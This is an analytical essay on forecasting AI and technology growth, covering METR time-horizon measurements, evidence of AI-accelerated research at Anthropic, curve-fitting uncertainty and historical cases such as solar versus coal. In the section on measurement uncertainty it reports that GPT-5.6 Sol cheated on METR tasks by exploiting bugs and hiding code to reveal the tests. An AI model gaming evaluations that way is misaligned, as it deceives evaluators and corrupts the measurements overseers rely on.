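In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil accepted that each approach to a problem gives exponential growth only until it exhausts its potential, but he argued that a new approach then takes over. Computing had already passed through five approaches: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law, the shrinking of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019, when their features would be only a few atoms wide. But he was confident that another approach would continue computing's exponential growth.

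OpenAI's account of training compute gives a smaller example of a limit that rose. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers trained on 10 to 100 graphics chips at once, and diminishing returns limited the value of using more. New training methods and specialized chips then raised that limit considerably. A forecaster who had fitted an S-curve to the older methods would have estimated a limit that was much too low.

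The physicist Theodore Modis, who forecasts with logistic curves, objects that apparently exponential growth in nature is the early part of an S-curve. A chain of S-curves can also flatten. If a new technology arrives every ten years and always raises the ceiling tenfold, the chain grows exponentially for as long as new technologies keep coming. But suppose the first raises the ceiling tenfold, the next 3.2-fold and the one after that 1.8-fold, each gain being the square root of the one before. The ceiling then never rises more than a hundredfold in total, however many technologies arrive. Kurzweil's argument therefore depends on new technologies arriving on time and being as big an improvement as their predecessors. Five earlier successes are some evidence that the next technology will do both, but they don't guarantee it.

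Events since 2001 partly support him. Lohn and Musser found that the price of computing had hardly fallen since 2017. Nvidia's leading chip of 2020 offered only 5% more standard calculations per dollar than its predecessor. Chips trained AI models two to three times faster than in 2017, but mainly by calculating less precisely, and that method was approaching its limits. Price-performance rose sharply after mid-2024, when a new generation of Nvidia chips came into use.

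A successor did arrive, as Kurzweil said it would, but the resulting doubling time of 1.7 years since 2023 is longer than the one year he reported in 2001. So successive technologies can keep growth going without preserving its rate, and a forecast of a date depends on the rate. New technology also doesn't remove every kind of limit. Better ways of running chips in parallel let researchers use more chips, but someone still had to pay for them.

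### Whether AI research can keep up the rate

AI systems that do research could replace some of the growth lost to limits on hardware. Kwa and colleagues expected in 2025 that these limits would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat and that more work on algorithms would partly offset this. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial amount of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. By April 2026, METR's best measurement was about 17 hours.

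The most direct evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers including Whitfill spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They looked at the scores of released and unreleased models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Scores had risen about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, according to figures the website Globaia took from METR's chart. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

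METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR attributes about 80% of it to AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted. If METR is right, progress has sped up without a matching change in compute, which can't happen in the main model of Whitfill and colleagues.

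In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much help from AI this would take. She works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so for the pace of overall progress to double, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for other causes. Improving algorithms takes both labor and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9.

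Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to multiply researchers' labor by more and more to hold progress at twice its old rate. Cotra guesses that after several months at that rate the multiplier must be about 10, though she considers this very uncertain. Anthropic's employees put their productivity gain at about 12-fold in informal polls, but people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

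A one-time boost to research labor raises the level of progress but not its long-run growth rate. Using the values in the appendix by Whitfill and colleagues, if research labor became ten times as productive and stayed that way, algorithms would eventually be about 4.3 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. That gain equals a little over a year of progress at the 3.5-fold yearly improvement they estimate. Algorithms would then improve at the old rate again, so AI can sustain a faster rate only if its contribution keeps growing.

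There are reasons to doubt that this has begun. Adding other companies' models to METR's data lowers the speed-up to 1.4. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and has since caught up, but too low if other companies' older models were better tuned to the tests. Epoch AI's index, which covers the whole industry, still showed steady growth of 14 points a year in November 2026.

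Before METR's report, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). He suspected that Claude Mythos's strong results might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that the released models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the growth rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores continue along the steeper line.

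Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, and progress may be slower on work that is less clearly defined.

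METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The limit on the laboratories' share of compute is probably more than 12 months away, so growth could still slow around 2030 even after a year without a bottleneck.

The published data fit both a one-time jump and a feedback loop in which each gain speeds up the next. According to Globaia's summary of the AI Futures Project's calculations, progress in 2027 will equal about two years of progress at the old rate if the current pace holds, or four to five years if the feedback loop is real.

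## How well growth rates can be measured, and what that does to forecasts

It is hard to tell whether AI research has sped up, partly because forecasters have to calculate growth rates from levels at different dates. An error in the levels that grows over time therefore becomes an error in the rate. If growth is speeding up or slowing down, the calculated rate also depends on which years the forecaster includes.

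### Doubling times by data window

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. In January 2026 METR published three figures from its larger set of tasks: 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. (The first of these relies on old measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest.)

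Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a month of work, or 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings. The table shows how long those doublings take at each rate, and how far a twofold error in the 12-hour figure would move the date.

| Data used | Doubling time | Months until a 167-hour horizon | Shift from a twofold error in the level |
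|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (2025 paper) | 207 days | 25.8 | 6.8 months |
| Since 2019 (January 2026) | 196 days | 24.5 | 6.5 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16.3 | 4.3 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11.1 | 2.9 months |

The choice of which period to estimate the growth rate from moves the forecast date by almost 15 months. A twofold error in the starting level moves it by less than half as much, even at the slowest rate. Random error within a single period also moves it less. METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts the forecast date for a month of work 13 to 20 months away.

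Using only the most recent data makes the estimated growth rate less precise. If models come out at a steady pace and scatter randomly around the trend, halving the period makes the slope's margin of error almost three times as large. A longer period reduces that error but averages over any change in the growth rate. The short period makes sense if growth sped up for good in 2024, and the long one if 2024 and 2025 were an unusual burst. The data aren't enough to choose between them, because the choice depends on what caused the faster growth and whether that cause will last.

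*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits trends from both 2019 and 2023. It estimates the uncertainty by drawing models at random 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. This accounts for chance in which models came out, but not for METR's choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. The paper also follows METR in leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, because those measurements are unreliable. However, dropping only the highest results can make the trend look flatter than it is.

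METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, adding more open-ended ones and some that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

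### Errors that tilt the trend

The January revision made growth look faster even though the models hadn't changed. On the new tasks, the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. This widened the gap between them from 5.7 doublings to 6.5. The time between their releases was the same, so growth from one to the other looked 13% faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

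In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had also exaggerated growth. Its software had penalized steep success curves, which made all of them too shallow. This tends to overestimate the task length at which a strong model succeeds half the time and underestimate it for a weak model. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. Losing that much would lengthen the average doubling time by 5% over the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, and by 12% over a window of only three doublings.

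A similar error may remain in the lengths assigned to the longest tasks. People had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. By its analysis, four fifths of such estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length. In data this noisy, the highest values are more likely to be too high than too low, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR assumes. This would inflate the horizons only of models good enough to complete them.

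METR estimated the effect of noise in the task lengths by adding more noise and working backwards from the change. It found little effect on models before Opus 4.5, but its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With only METR's private tasks, the estimate fell to 5 hours 20 minutes. The method is rough, and METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

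If the lowest of these figures is right, the forecast has both a lower starting point and slower growth, because Opus 4.6 is where the trend line ends and the forecast begins. On a line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6, 35 months later, a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 means that the horizon doubled every 4.6 months and would reach a month of work in another 17 months. With a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, the doubling time is 5.4 months and reaching a month of work would take 27 months. About five of the extra months come from the lower starting point and four from the slower growth. A line fitted through many models would be less sensitive to the last one, but the two errors would still add up.

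Another bias may make growth look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust to most changes but could not test whether stronger programmers had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the long tasks would take an average programmer longer than METR's figures suggest, and horizons would have grown faster than measured.

Another problem is that horizons between 2 and 30 minutes can lengthen with little gain in ability, as Nguyen and Fithian found. Their estimates for GPT-4-era models differ from METR's, sometimes falling outside METR's confidence intervals, and any trend measured from 2023 starts with those models. But when they plotted ability on a unitless scale, the result almost exactly matched METR's chart. They don't dispute the exponential trend, though they see no reason why the relation between length and difficulty should stay the same for tasks longer than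 a day.

### Definitions that change the rate

Changing the definition of a time horizon can change its level with little effect on its growth rate. Horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%, but *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives METR's doubling times as 213 days at 80% and 212 days at 50%.

The measured growth rate also changes when models are compared with people. METR's human testers failed more often on longer tasks too, and a curve fitted to their results gives them only a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is more reliable than METR's testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the usual one doubled every 6.8 months. On an exponential trend, the human-relative horizon would reach a month of work in December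 2026, and the usual one would reach it in November 2030.

The rate is faster partly because of how the measure is defined. As a model's success curve approaches the human one, the point where they cross moves towards infinity, even if the model's reliability improves steadily. METR also puts little weight on the human success rates, because its testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

Growth may also be slower on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, argues that the length of tasks AI can do with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is only about one doubling at the recent pace, a short period for estimating a rate. The essay's stronger argument is that benchmarks favor tasks a computer can grade, and that developers can train models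 directly on such tasks.

### A level more uncertain than the distance to the target

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the tests it was supposed to pass by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. The measured horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts.

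| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Doublings to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.9 |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.2 |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given | already passed |

The highest and lowest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, and the lowest is 3.9 doublings short of a month of work. At 131 days per doubling, the lowest estimate implies that a month of work is 17 months away, while the highest implies that it has already been reached. Measuring the growth rate better wouldn't help a forecaster choose between the two estimates.

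METR considers none of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals. That is reasonable, but the conclusion about the model's level rests partly on the growth rate, so it isn't independent evidence for that rate.

Opus 4.6's time horizon was already hard to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. That is 3.7 doublings, almost as many as it takes to get from 12 hours to a month of work. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee doubts that anyone can tell whether this acceleration is real.

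Near the limit of the test, better results can even lower the estimated horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, though it had actually failed some of them, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which lengthened the estimated horizon, and METR had too few very long tasks to show where success really drops below half.

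### Four curves through the same data

All these figures assume exponential growth. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested that assumption with an item-response model, a method developed for exams. Such a model estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, so that a student who happened to get hard questions isn't marked down for it. In its usual form, the probability of a correct answer is

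1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. Moss modeled a task's difficulty as rising with the logarithm of the time people need, plus a random amount for each task, since two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Ability follows one of four curves based on a model's release date. On a straight line, ability rises by the same amount each year, so the horizon grows exponentially. On a quadratic curve, growth accelerates. A power law can speed up or slow down, and an S-shaped curve levels off.

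The four curves fit the data about equally well, both in their predictions for data left out of the fit and in the accuracy of their probabilities. They differ about the future. The table gives average threshold dates at 50% success, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions hold.)

| Curve for ability | One month of work | 125 years of work |
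|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-shaped | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic curve reach the nearer target 10 months apart and the farther one 31 months apart. On the straight line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, so a forecaster can know the growth rate fairly precisely and still know little about whether it will last. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats METR's human times as exact.

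Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, as the AI 2027 curve does. Moss started with a range of plausible dates, and fitting the curve to METR's horizons hardly changed that range. The horizons therefore give almost no information about the date, which a forecast of this kind depends on.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reached a similar result with a simpler method. It fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to METR's 50% horizons, penalized the hyperbola for its extra parameter, and gave the exponential a weight of 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45. In March 2025, METR had found that the exponential fit much better, but its data ended earlier and included GPT-2 and GPT-3, which the later comparison left out.

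### A tenfold cut that costs about a year

The level of the horizon also depends on what "80% success" means. It can mean an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty for its length, which Moss calls the typical horizon, or an 80% chance on a task drawn at random from all those of that length, which Moss calls the marginal horizon. The second is harder to reach because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. Moss finds the marginal horizon roughly ten times shorter.

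By Moss's summary, this large cut moves forecasts by no more than about a year. The detailed results range from 10 to 20 months:

| Curve for ability | One month of work, typical | One month of work, marginal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | February 2029 | October 2030 | 20 months |
| Power law | April 2028 | June 2029 | 14 months |
| Quadratic | February 2028 | January 2029 | 11 months |

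For the target of 125 years, the delay is 20 months on the straight line and 12 and 10 months on the other two curves. Those two delays are shorter because the doubling times on their curves shrink. A tenfold cut is 3.3 doublings, which would add only 14 months at 4.3 months each, so the 20-month delay on the straight line implies a larger cut. Moss's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet confirm this. Its typical horizon is 21.1 minutes and its marginal one is 0.8 minutes, a 26-fold difference, or 4.7 doublings.

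For a month of work, the level matters about as much as the shape of the curve, but for 125 years of work the shape matters more. There, switching from the straight line to the quadratic curve at typical difficulty moves the forecast date by almost three years.

METR's researchers and collaborators replied below the post. One pointed out that the data go back to 2019 and expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the curves to all the data and found that they still fit about equally well, though a bend in the trend made every smooth curve fit less well.

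The same researcher disputed Moss's claim that METR reports the typical horizon. METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks, so its figure should be closer to the marginal horizon. For what was probably Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's figures were about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal one. Moss conceded that the description of METR's method was wrong.

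A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to use, but had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the strongest models. The difference is probably due to how the models handle tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions. Moss's model treats errors in the estimated lengths of those tasks as real differences in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon, whereas the statistician modeled them separately from the timed tasks.

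Two careful analyses of much the same results put the 80% horizon on opposite sides of METR's own figure. For Opus 4.5, they would give about 84 minutes and 5 minutes, which are four doublings apart. At 4.3 months per doubling, this difference in level alone amounts to 17 months.

### Why early data don't reveal a ceiling

METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Without one, small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

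The formula for the logistic curve shows how small they are. If Y is the current level and K the ceiling, the quantity

Y / (1 − Y/K)

grows exactly exponentially. The curve is therefore below that exponential by the fraction Y/K. At a horizon of 12 hours, a ceiling of 1,200 hours puts the curve 1% below, a ceiling of 120 hours puts it 10% below and a ceiling of 60 hours 20%. METR's correction in March 2026 lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. An error of that size in the latest measurement could hide a ceiling of 60 hours, and with such a ceiling no model would ever reach a month of work.

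Moss's S-shaped curve, which caps ability rather than the horizon itself, is an example of the same problem. It fits the past as well as the other curves do, but it almost never reaches the nearer target.

### Forecast errors in the cost of technologies

AI forecasts are too recent to check over decades, but older technologies have long cost records. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used these records to test simple extrapolation for 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and solar panels.

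A technology's cost can be modeled as a random walk with drift. Every year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. After a shock, the cost continues from its new level instead of returning to its old trend line. A forecaster who accepts this model should therefore start from the latest measurement, even if it is above or below the trend.

Suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. If K is the typical size of a shock, the variance of the forecast error (its average squared size) is

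K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks that will occur after the forecast. The second comes from the error in the growth rate, which the forecaster repeats every year, so that it grows with the square of τ. The two are equal when τ equals m. With five years of data, the errors are:

| Years ahead | Typical error, in multiples of K | Share of the variance due to the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
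| 1 | 1.1 | 17% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 67% |
| 20 | 10 | 80% |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on past data by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from five-year stretches of each record and comparing the forecasts with what happened. A shock in one year tended to carry over into the next, which made the errors larger than this formula gives. Once they allowed for that, the errors of very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. Technologies that improved faster also tended to improve less steadily.

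Solar panel costs fell by an estimated 10% or so a year, with typical shocks of about 15%. With 20 years of such data, a forecaster would expect a sevenfold fall over the next 20 years. The formula gives a typical error of 0.15 × √40, or 0.95 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of 2.6 either way. Today's price adds almost nothing to that error, because anyone can look it up.

A time horizon is much harder to measure than a price, so error in measuring the level would be a third source of forecast error. But the rule about τ and m still applies roughly. METR's window since 2024 covered about two years when METR published it, so in this model, if that window is used to forecast more than two years ahead, more of the error would come from estimating the growth rate than from later shocks.

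### How well people judge growth

People who extrapolate by intuition tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people the start of a rapidly growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it. Often two thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Participants underestimated faster growth by more, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers.

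Later evidence on instruction is more encouraging. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, by Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast, reports tests of Americans in March 2020. Participants also tended to see the spread of the virus as more linear than it was, but those warned about this bias gave higher estimates of its growth. Plotting a series on a logarithmic scale reduces the need for intuition, but it doesn't help forecasters choose between a straight line and a curve.

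Professional forecasters have underestimated AI progress too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) and experts in the subjects covered. It later checked the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). One set of questions asked for the best AI scores by mid-2025 on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had assigned average probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20% to the scores that AI systems reached. Experts also expected slower progress but did better, at 21%, 25% and 44%.

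These errors aren't a clear case of exponential growth bias. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so they don't grow exponentially for long, and forecasters have to judge how hard the remaining questions are. The same participants overestimated progress in climate technologies such as green hydrogen.

Their largest error was in forecasting when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The experts' median forecast was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. Counting from 2022, they expected it to take 8 and 13 years, and it took 3. They may have underestimated how fast AI was improving or overestimated how much improvement the medal required, and the date alone isn't enough to tell which.

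## What past races between technologies show

Many older technologies have competed for decades, so their records can test whether a faster-improving technology overtakes a rival that started ahead. Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, and his colleagues make the strongest version of this claim. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) write that a technology improving much faster than its competitor will almost always dominate the market eventually, perhaps even shortly, "except for a few resistant niches". Guo, Park and Magee (2016) repeat the claim without the exception in *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure*.

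### How Magee's group measures improvement

The group chooses a measure of what buyers want from a technology, such as watts of solar panel per dollar. It then collects values of that measure over time and fits an exponential curve to them. It calls the curve's continuous growth rate the improvement rate. Across 28 technologies, this rate averaged 23% a year and ranged from 3%, which doubles performance in 23 years, to 65%, which doubles it in about 13 months.

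Few technologies have records long enough to show how fast they improve, and finding the data for one can take more than 30 hours. Benson and Magee therefore looked in patents for signs of fast improvement. Their best formula uses the average publication year of a technology's patents and the average number of citations they receive from other patents within three years. One extra early citation per patent raises the predicted rate of improvement by about 14 percentage points. The formula accounts for 64% of the variation in rates among the 28 technologies they studied. The number of patents alone had no statistically significant relationship with the rate.

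Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended the method to 1,757 fields, which cover 97% of US patents from 1976 to 2015. They estimated each field's improvement rate from how central its patents are in the citation network, meaning how often those patents lie on the paths that link other patents. The estimated rates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to 228.8% for managing computer networks. More than four fifths of the fields improve by less than 25% a year.

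The highest estimates are much less reliable than those in the middle of the range. Singh and Triulzi fitted their formula to 30 technologies with measured performance, and the rate it predicts rises exponentially with centrality, multiplying by nearly 1.9 for each increase of 0.1 on centrality's scale from 0 to 1. The fastest of Benson and Magee's 28 measured technologies improved 65% a year, so estimates above 200% are far outside the range of their measurements.

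### From better performance to more sales

Benson and Magee infer which technology will dominate from steady rates of improvement and calculations of when one technology would overtake another. They didn't follow pairs of rivals to see which one sold more.

The group's closest work to a market test is *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017), which compared 18 products, from the car to the DVD player. In the early stages of adoption, Americans took up a product faster when its core technology was improving faster. In the simplest fitted equation, an improvement rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 36% faster growth in ownership up to 10% of potential users, or 24% after adjusting for price and type of buyer. Between 30% and 50% ownership, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

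All 18 products eventually reached more than half of their potential users, so the sample can show that faster improvement speeds up adoption, but not that it decides which technology succeeds. A slow rate doesn't prevent success either. Woo and Magee treat the electric motor as the technology behind five household appliances, and all five became common although the motor improved only 2.9% a year. Refrigerators went from 10% to 30% of homes more than four times as fast as washing machines, even though the technology and its rate of improvement were the same for both.

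### Performance curves that cross twice or never

*Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), by Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, compares technologies that served the same buyers. It covers 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. Sood and Tellis defined each technology by its scientific principle, because calling a technology "disruptive" only after it has won makes the theory of disruption true by definition. They then tracked each technology's performance year by year on its market's main measure, such as resolution for printers.

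Sood and Tellis found that the performance curves of old and new technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed. This differs from the usual account, in which a new technology starts below the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. Most of the technologies they studied also improved in jumps, separated by long periods without any progress.

In a summary of their later work, Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost two decades, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. A forecaster who had measured both rates during the stagnation would have expected arc discharge to stay ahead. They also note that a technology's success doesn't guarantee success for the firm that introduced it. Optel introduced liquid-crystal displays, but Samsung became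 the market leader.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tested these irregular paths as a forecasting tool. Across 25 technologies in six markets, a model of steps and waits predicted better than smooth curves, including exponential growth and S-curves. Neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law, a similar rule for hard disk capacity, held for every technology, even within a single market.

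Singh and colleagues reply that such irregularities fade in long records. They track the best performance achieved by any product, rather than the progress of one product line or component, and find that it varies randomly around an exponential trend. Both descriptions can be right, since jumps every few years can average out to a steady rate over half a century. But if the outcome of a race depends on which technology is ahead in a particular decade, a forecast based on the long-run average can be wrong about the winner.

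### The sailing-ship effect

A crossing time computed from past rates assumes that the old technology will keep improving at the same pace. But its makers may try harder to improve it once a rival threatens them. Economists call this the sailing-ship effect, after the improvements that shipbuilders made to sailing ships when steamships appeared in the 1820s.

Suppose a new technology starts ten times worse than the old one and improves 20% a year, compounded continuously, while the old one stands still. The new technology catches up after ln 10 divided by 0.2, or 11.5 years. If the threat leads the old technology's makers to improve it by 8% a year, the difference in rates falls to 12 percentage points and catching up takes 19 years. By then the new technology has to match an old one that is 4.6 times as good as it was at the start. If the makers improved the old technology by 20% a year,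 the new one would never catch up.

Filatrella and De Liso (2019), in *Predicting one type of technological motion?*, derive this delay from competition between two firms. Each firm sets its research spending to maximize profit, and its share of sales is its product's performance divided by the sum of both products' performance. Research improves performance less and less as a technology nears its physical limit. In their simulations, whether the old technology is overtaken depends on how productive each firm's research is, how high the two technologies' limits are, and how much interest the firms pay.

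The model largely assumes this effect, because its firms spend nothing on research unless they have a rival, so any competition makes the old technology improve. Real firms often improve their products even when no new technology threatens them. The historian Sandro Mendonça argued in 2013 that even sailing ships made most of their improvements before steam was a serious competitor. Sood and colleagues found that more competing technologies were associated with smaller improvements and longer waits between them, not a general speed-up. A forecaster can't assume that the old technology will respond, but should check how far a response would move the point where the new technology overtakes it.

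### Solar power against coal

Solar power is the best case for Magee's claim. Gregory Nemet's *Beyond the learning curve* (2006) reports that the cost of solar panels fell from about $25 a watt in 1980 to $3.70 in 2001, adjusted for inflation. That is a continuous rate of decline of about 9% a year. To predict the crossing date, a forecaster also needs the panel price at which solar electricity would cost the same as coal power.

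A panel rated at one watt produces about 2 kilowatt-hours a year in a sunny place. If coal power costs 11 cents a kilowatt-hour, a typical figure for a new American plant in 2009, that output is worth 22 cents. An owner who borrows at 10% and repays over 25 years must recover about 11% of the cost each year, so the whole installation can cost up to $2 a watt. If panels make up half of that, they can cost up to $1 a watt.

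In 2001, panels cost 3.7 times that much. The crossing time is ln 3.7 divided by 0.092, or 14 years, which gives 2015. Starting from the 25-fold gap in 1980 gives the same year. If coal power cost half as much, the crossing would come about seven and a half years later, in 2023.

The investment bank Lazard estimates what electricity from new American power plants costs over the plants' lifetimes, without subsidies. The table gives its averages in dollars per megawatt-hour.

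| Year | Large solar plants | Coal | Gas (combined cycle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 359 | 111 | 83 |
| 2013 | about 100 | 105 | 74 |
| 2016 | 55 | 102 | 63 |
| 2019 | 40 | 109 | 56 |

Solar power became cheaper than coal in about 2013, two years before the date computed from the early figures. It became cheaper than gas two or three years later. The computed date for coal was close partly by luck. A shortage of purified silicon had kept panels expensive in the mid-2000s, and a forecaster who started from Lazard's 2009 figures and the old 9% rate would have predicted 2022. But the cost of solar power fell about 27% a year between 2009 and 2013, as new factories opened, many of them in China.

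Experts' forecasts were much further off. Rupert Way, Matthew Ives and colleagues, in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), collected 2,905 projections of solar costs for the 2010s from the large models that climate policy relies on. On average, the projections had costs falling by 2.6% a year, and none had them falling by more than 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. At 2.6% a year, solar power would not have closed its 2009 cost gap with coal until about 2054.

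The International Energy Agency made a similar mistake about solar installations. Its yearly outlooks repeatedly projected that the amount of capacity added each year would stay roughly flat, but it kept growing. World solar capacity rose from about 1 gigawatt in 2000 to more than 1,800 in 2024, which is nearly eleven doublings. Solar grew this large from a tiny starting level because the growth continued for so long.

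Solar also won because competing energy sources hardly improved. Way and colleagues find no long-run trend in the inflation-adjusted prices of coal, oil and gas over 140 years. Forecasting when solar would overtake them was therefore close to forecasting when it would reach a fixed price, and a moderate error in solar's rate of improvement shifted that date by only a few years.

Solar power hasn't yet replaced most coal power, even though it is cheaper by Lazard's figures, which leave out the cost of supplying power at night. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024 and coal about a third. Mercure (2012), in *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes*, explains why sales can change long after costs do. Owners replace equipment mainly when it wears out, and an industry can expand its factories only so fast. When two technologies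 compete, the new one's share of capacity follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. While that share is tiny, it grows at a rate of 1/T, where T is a changeover time that depends on how long equipment lasts and how fast firms can build more.

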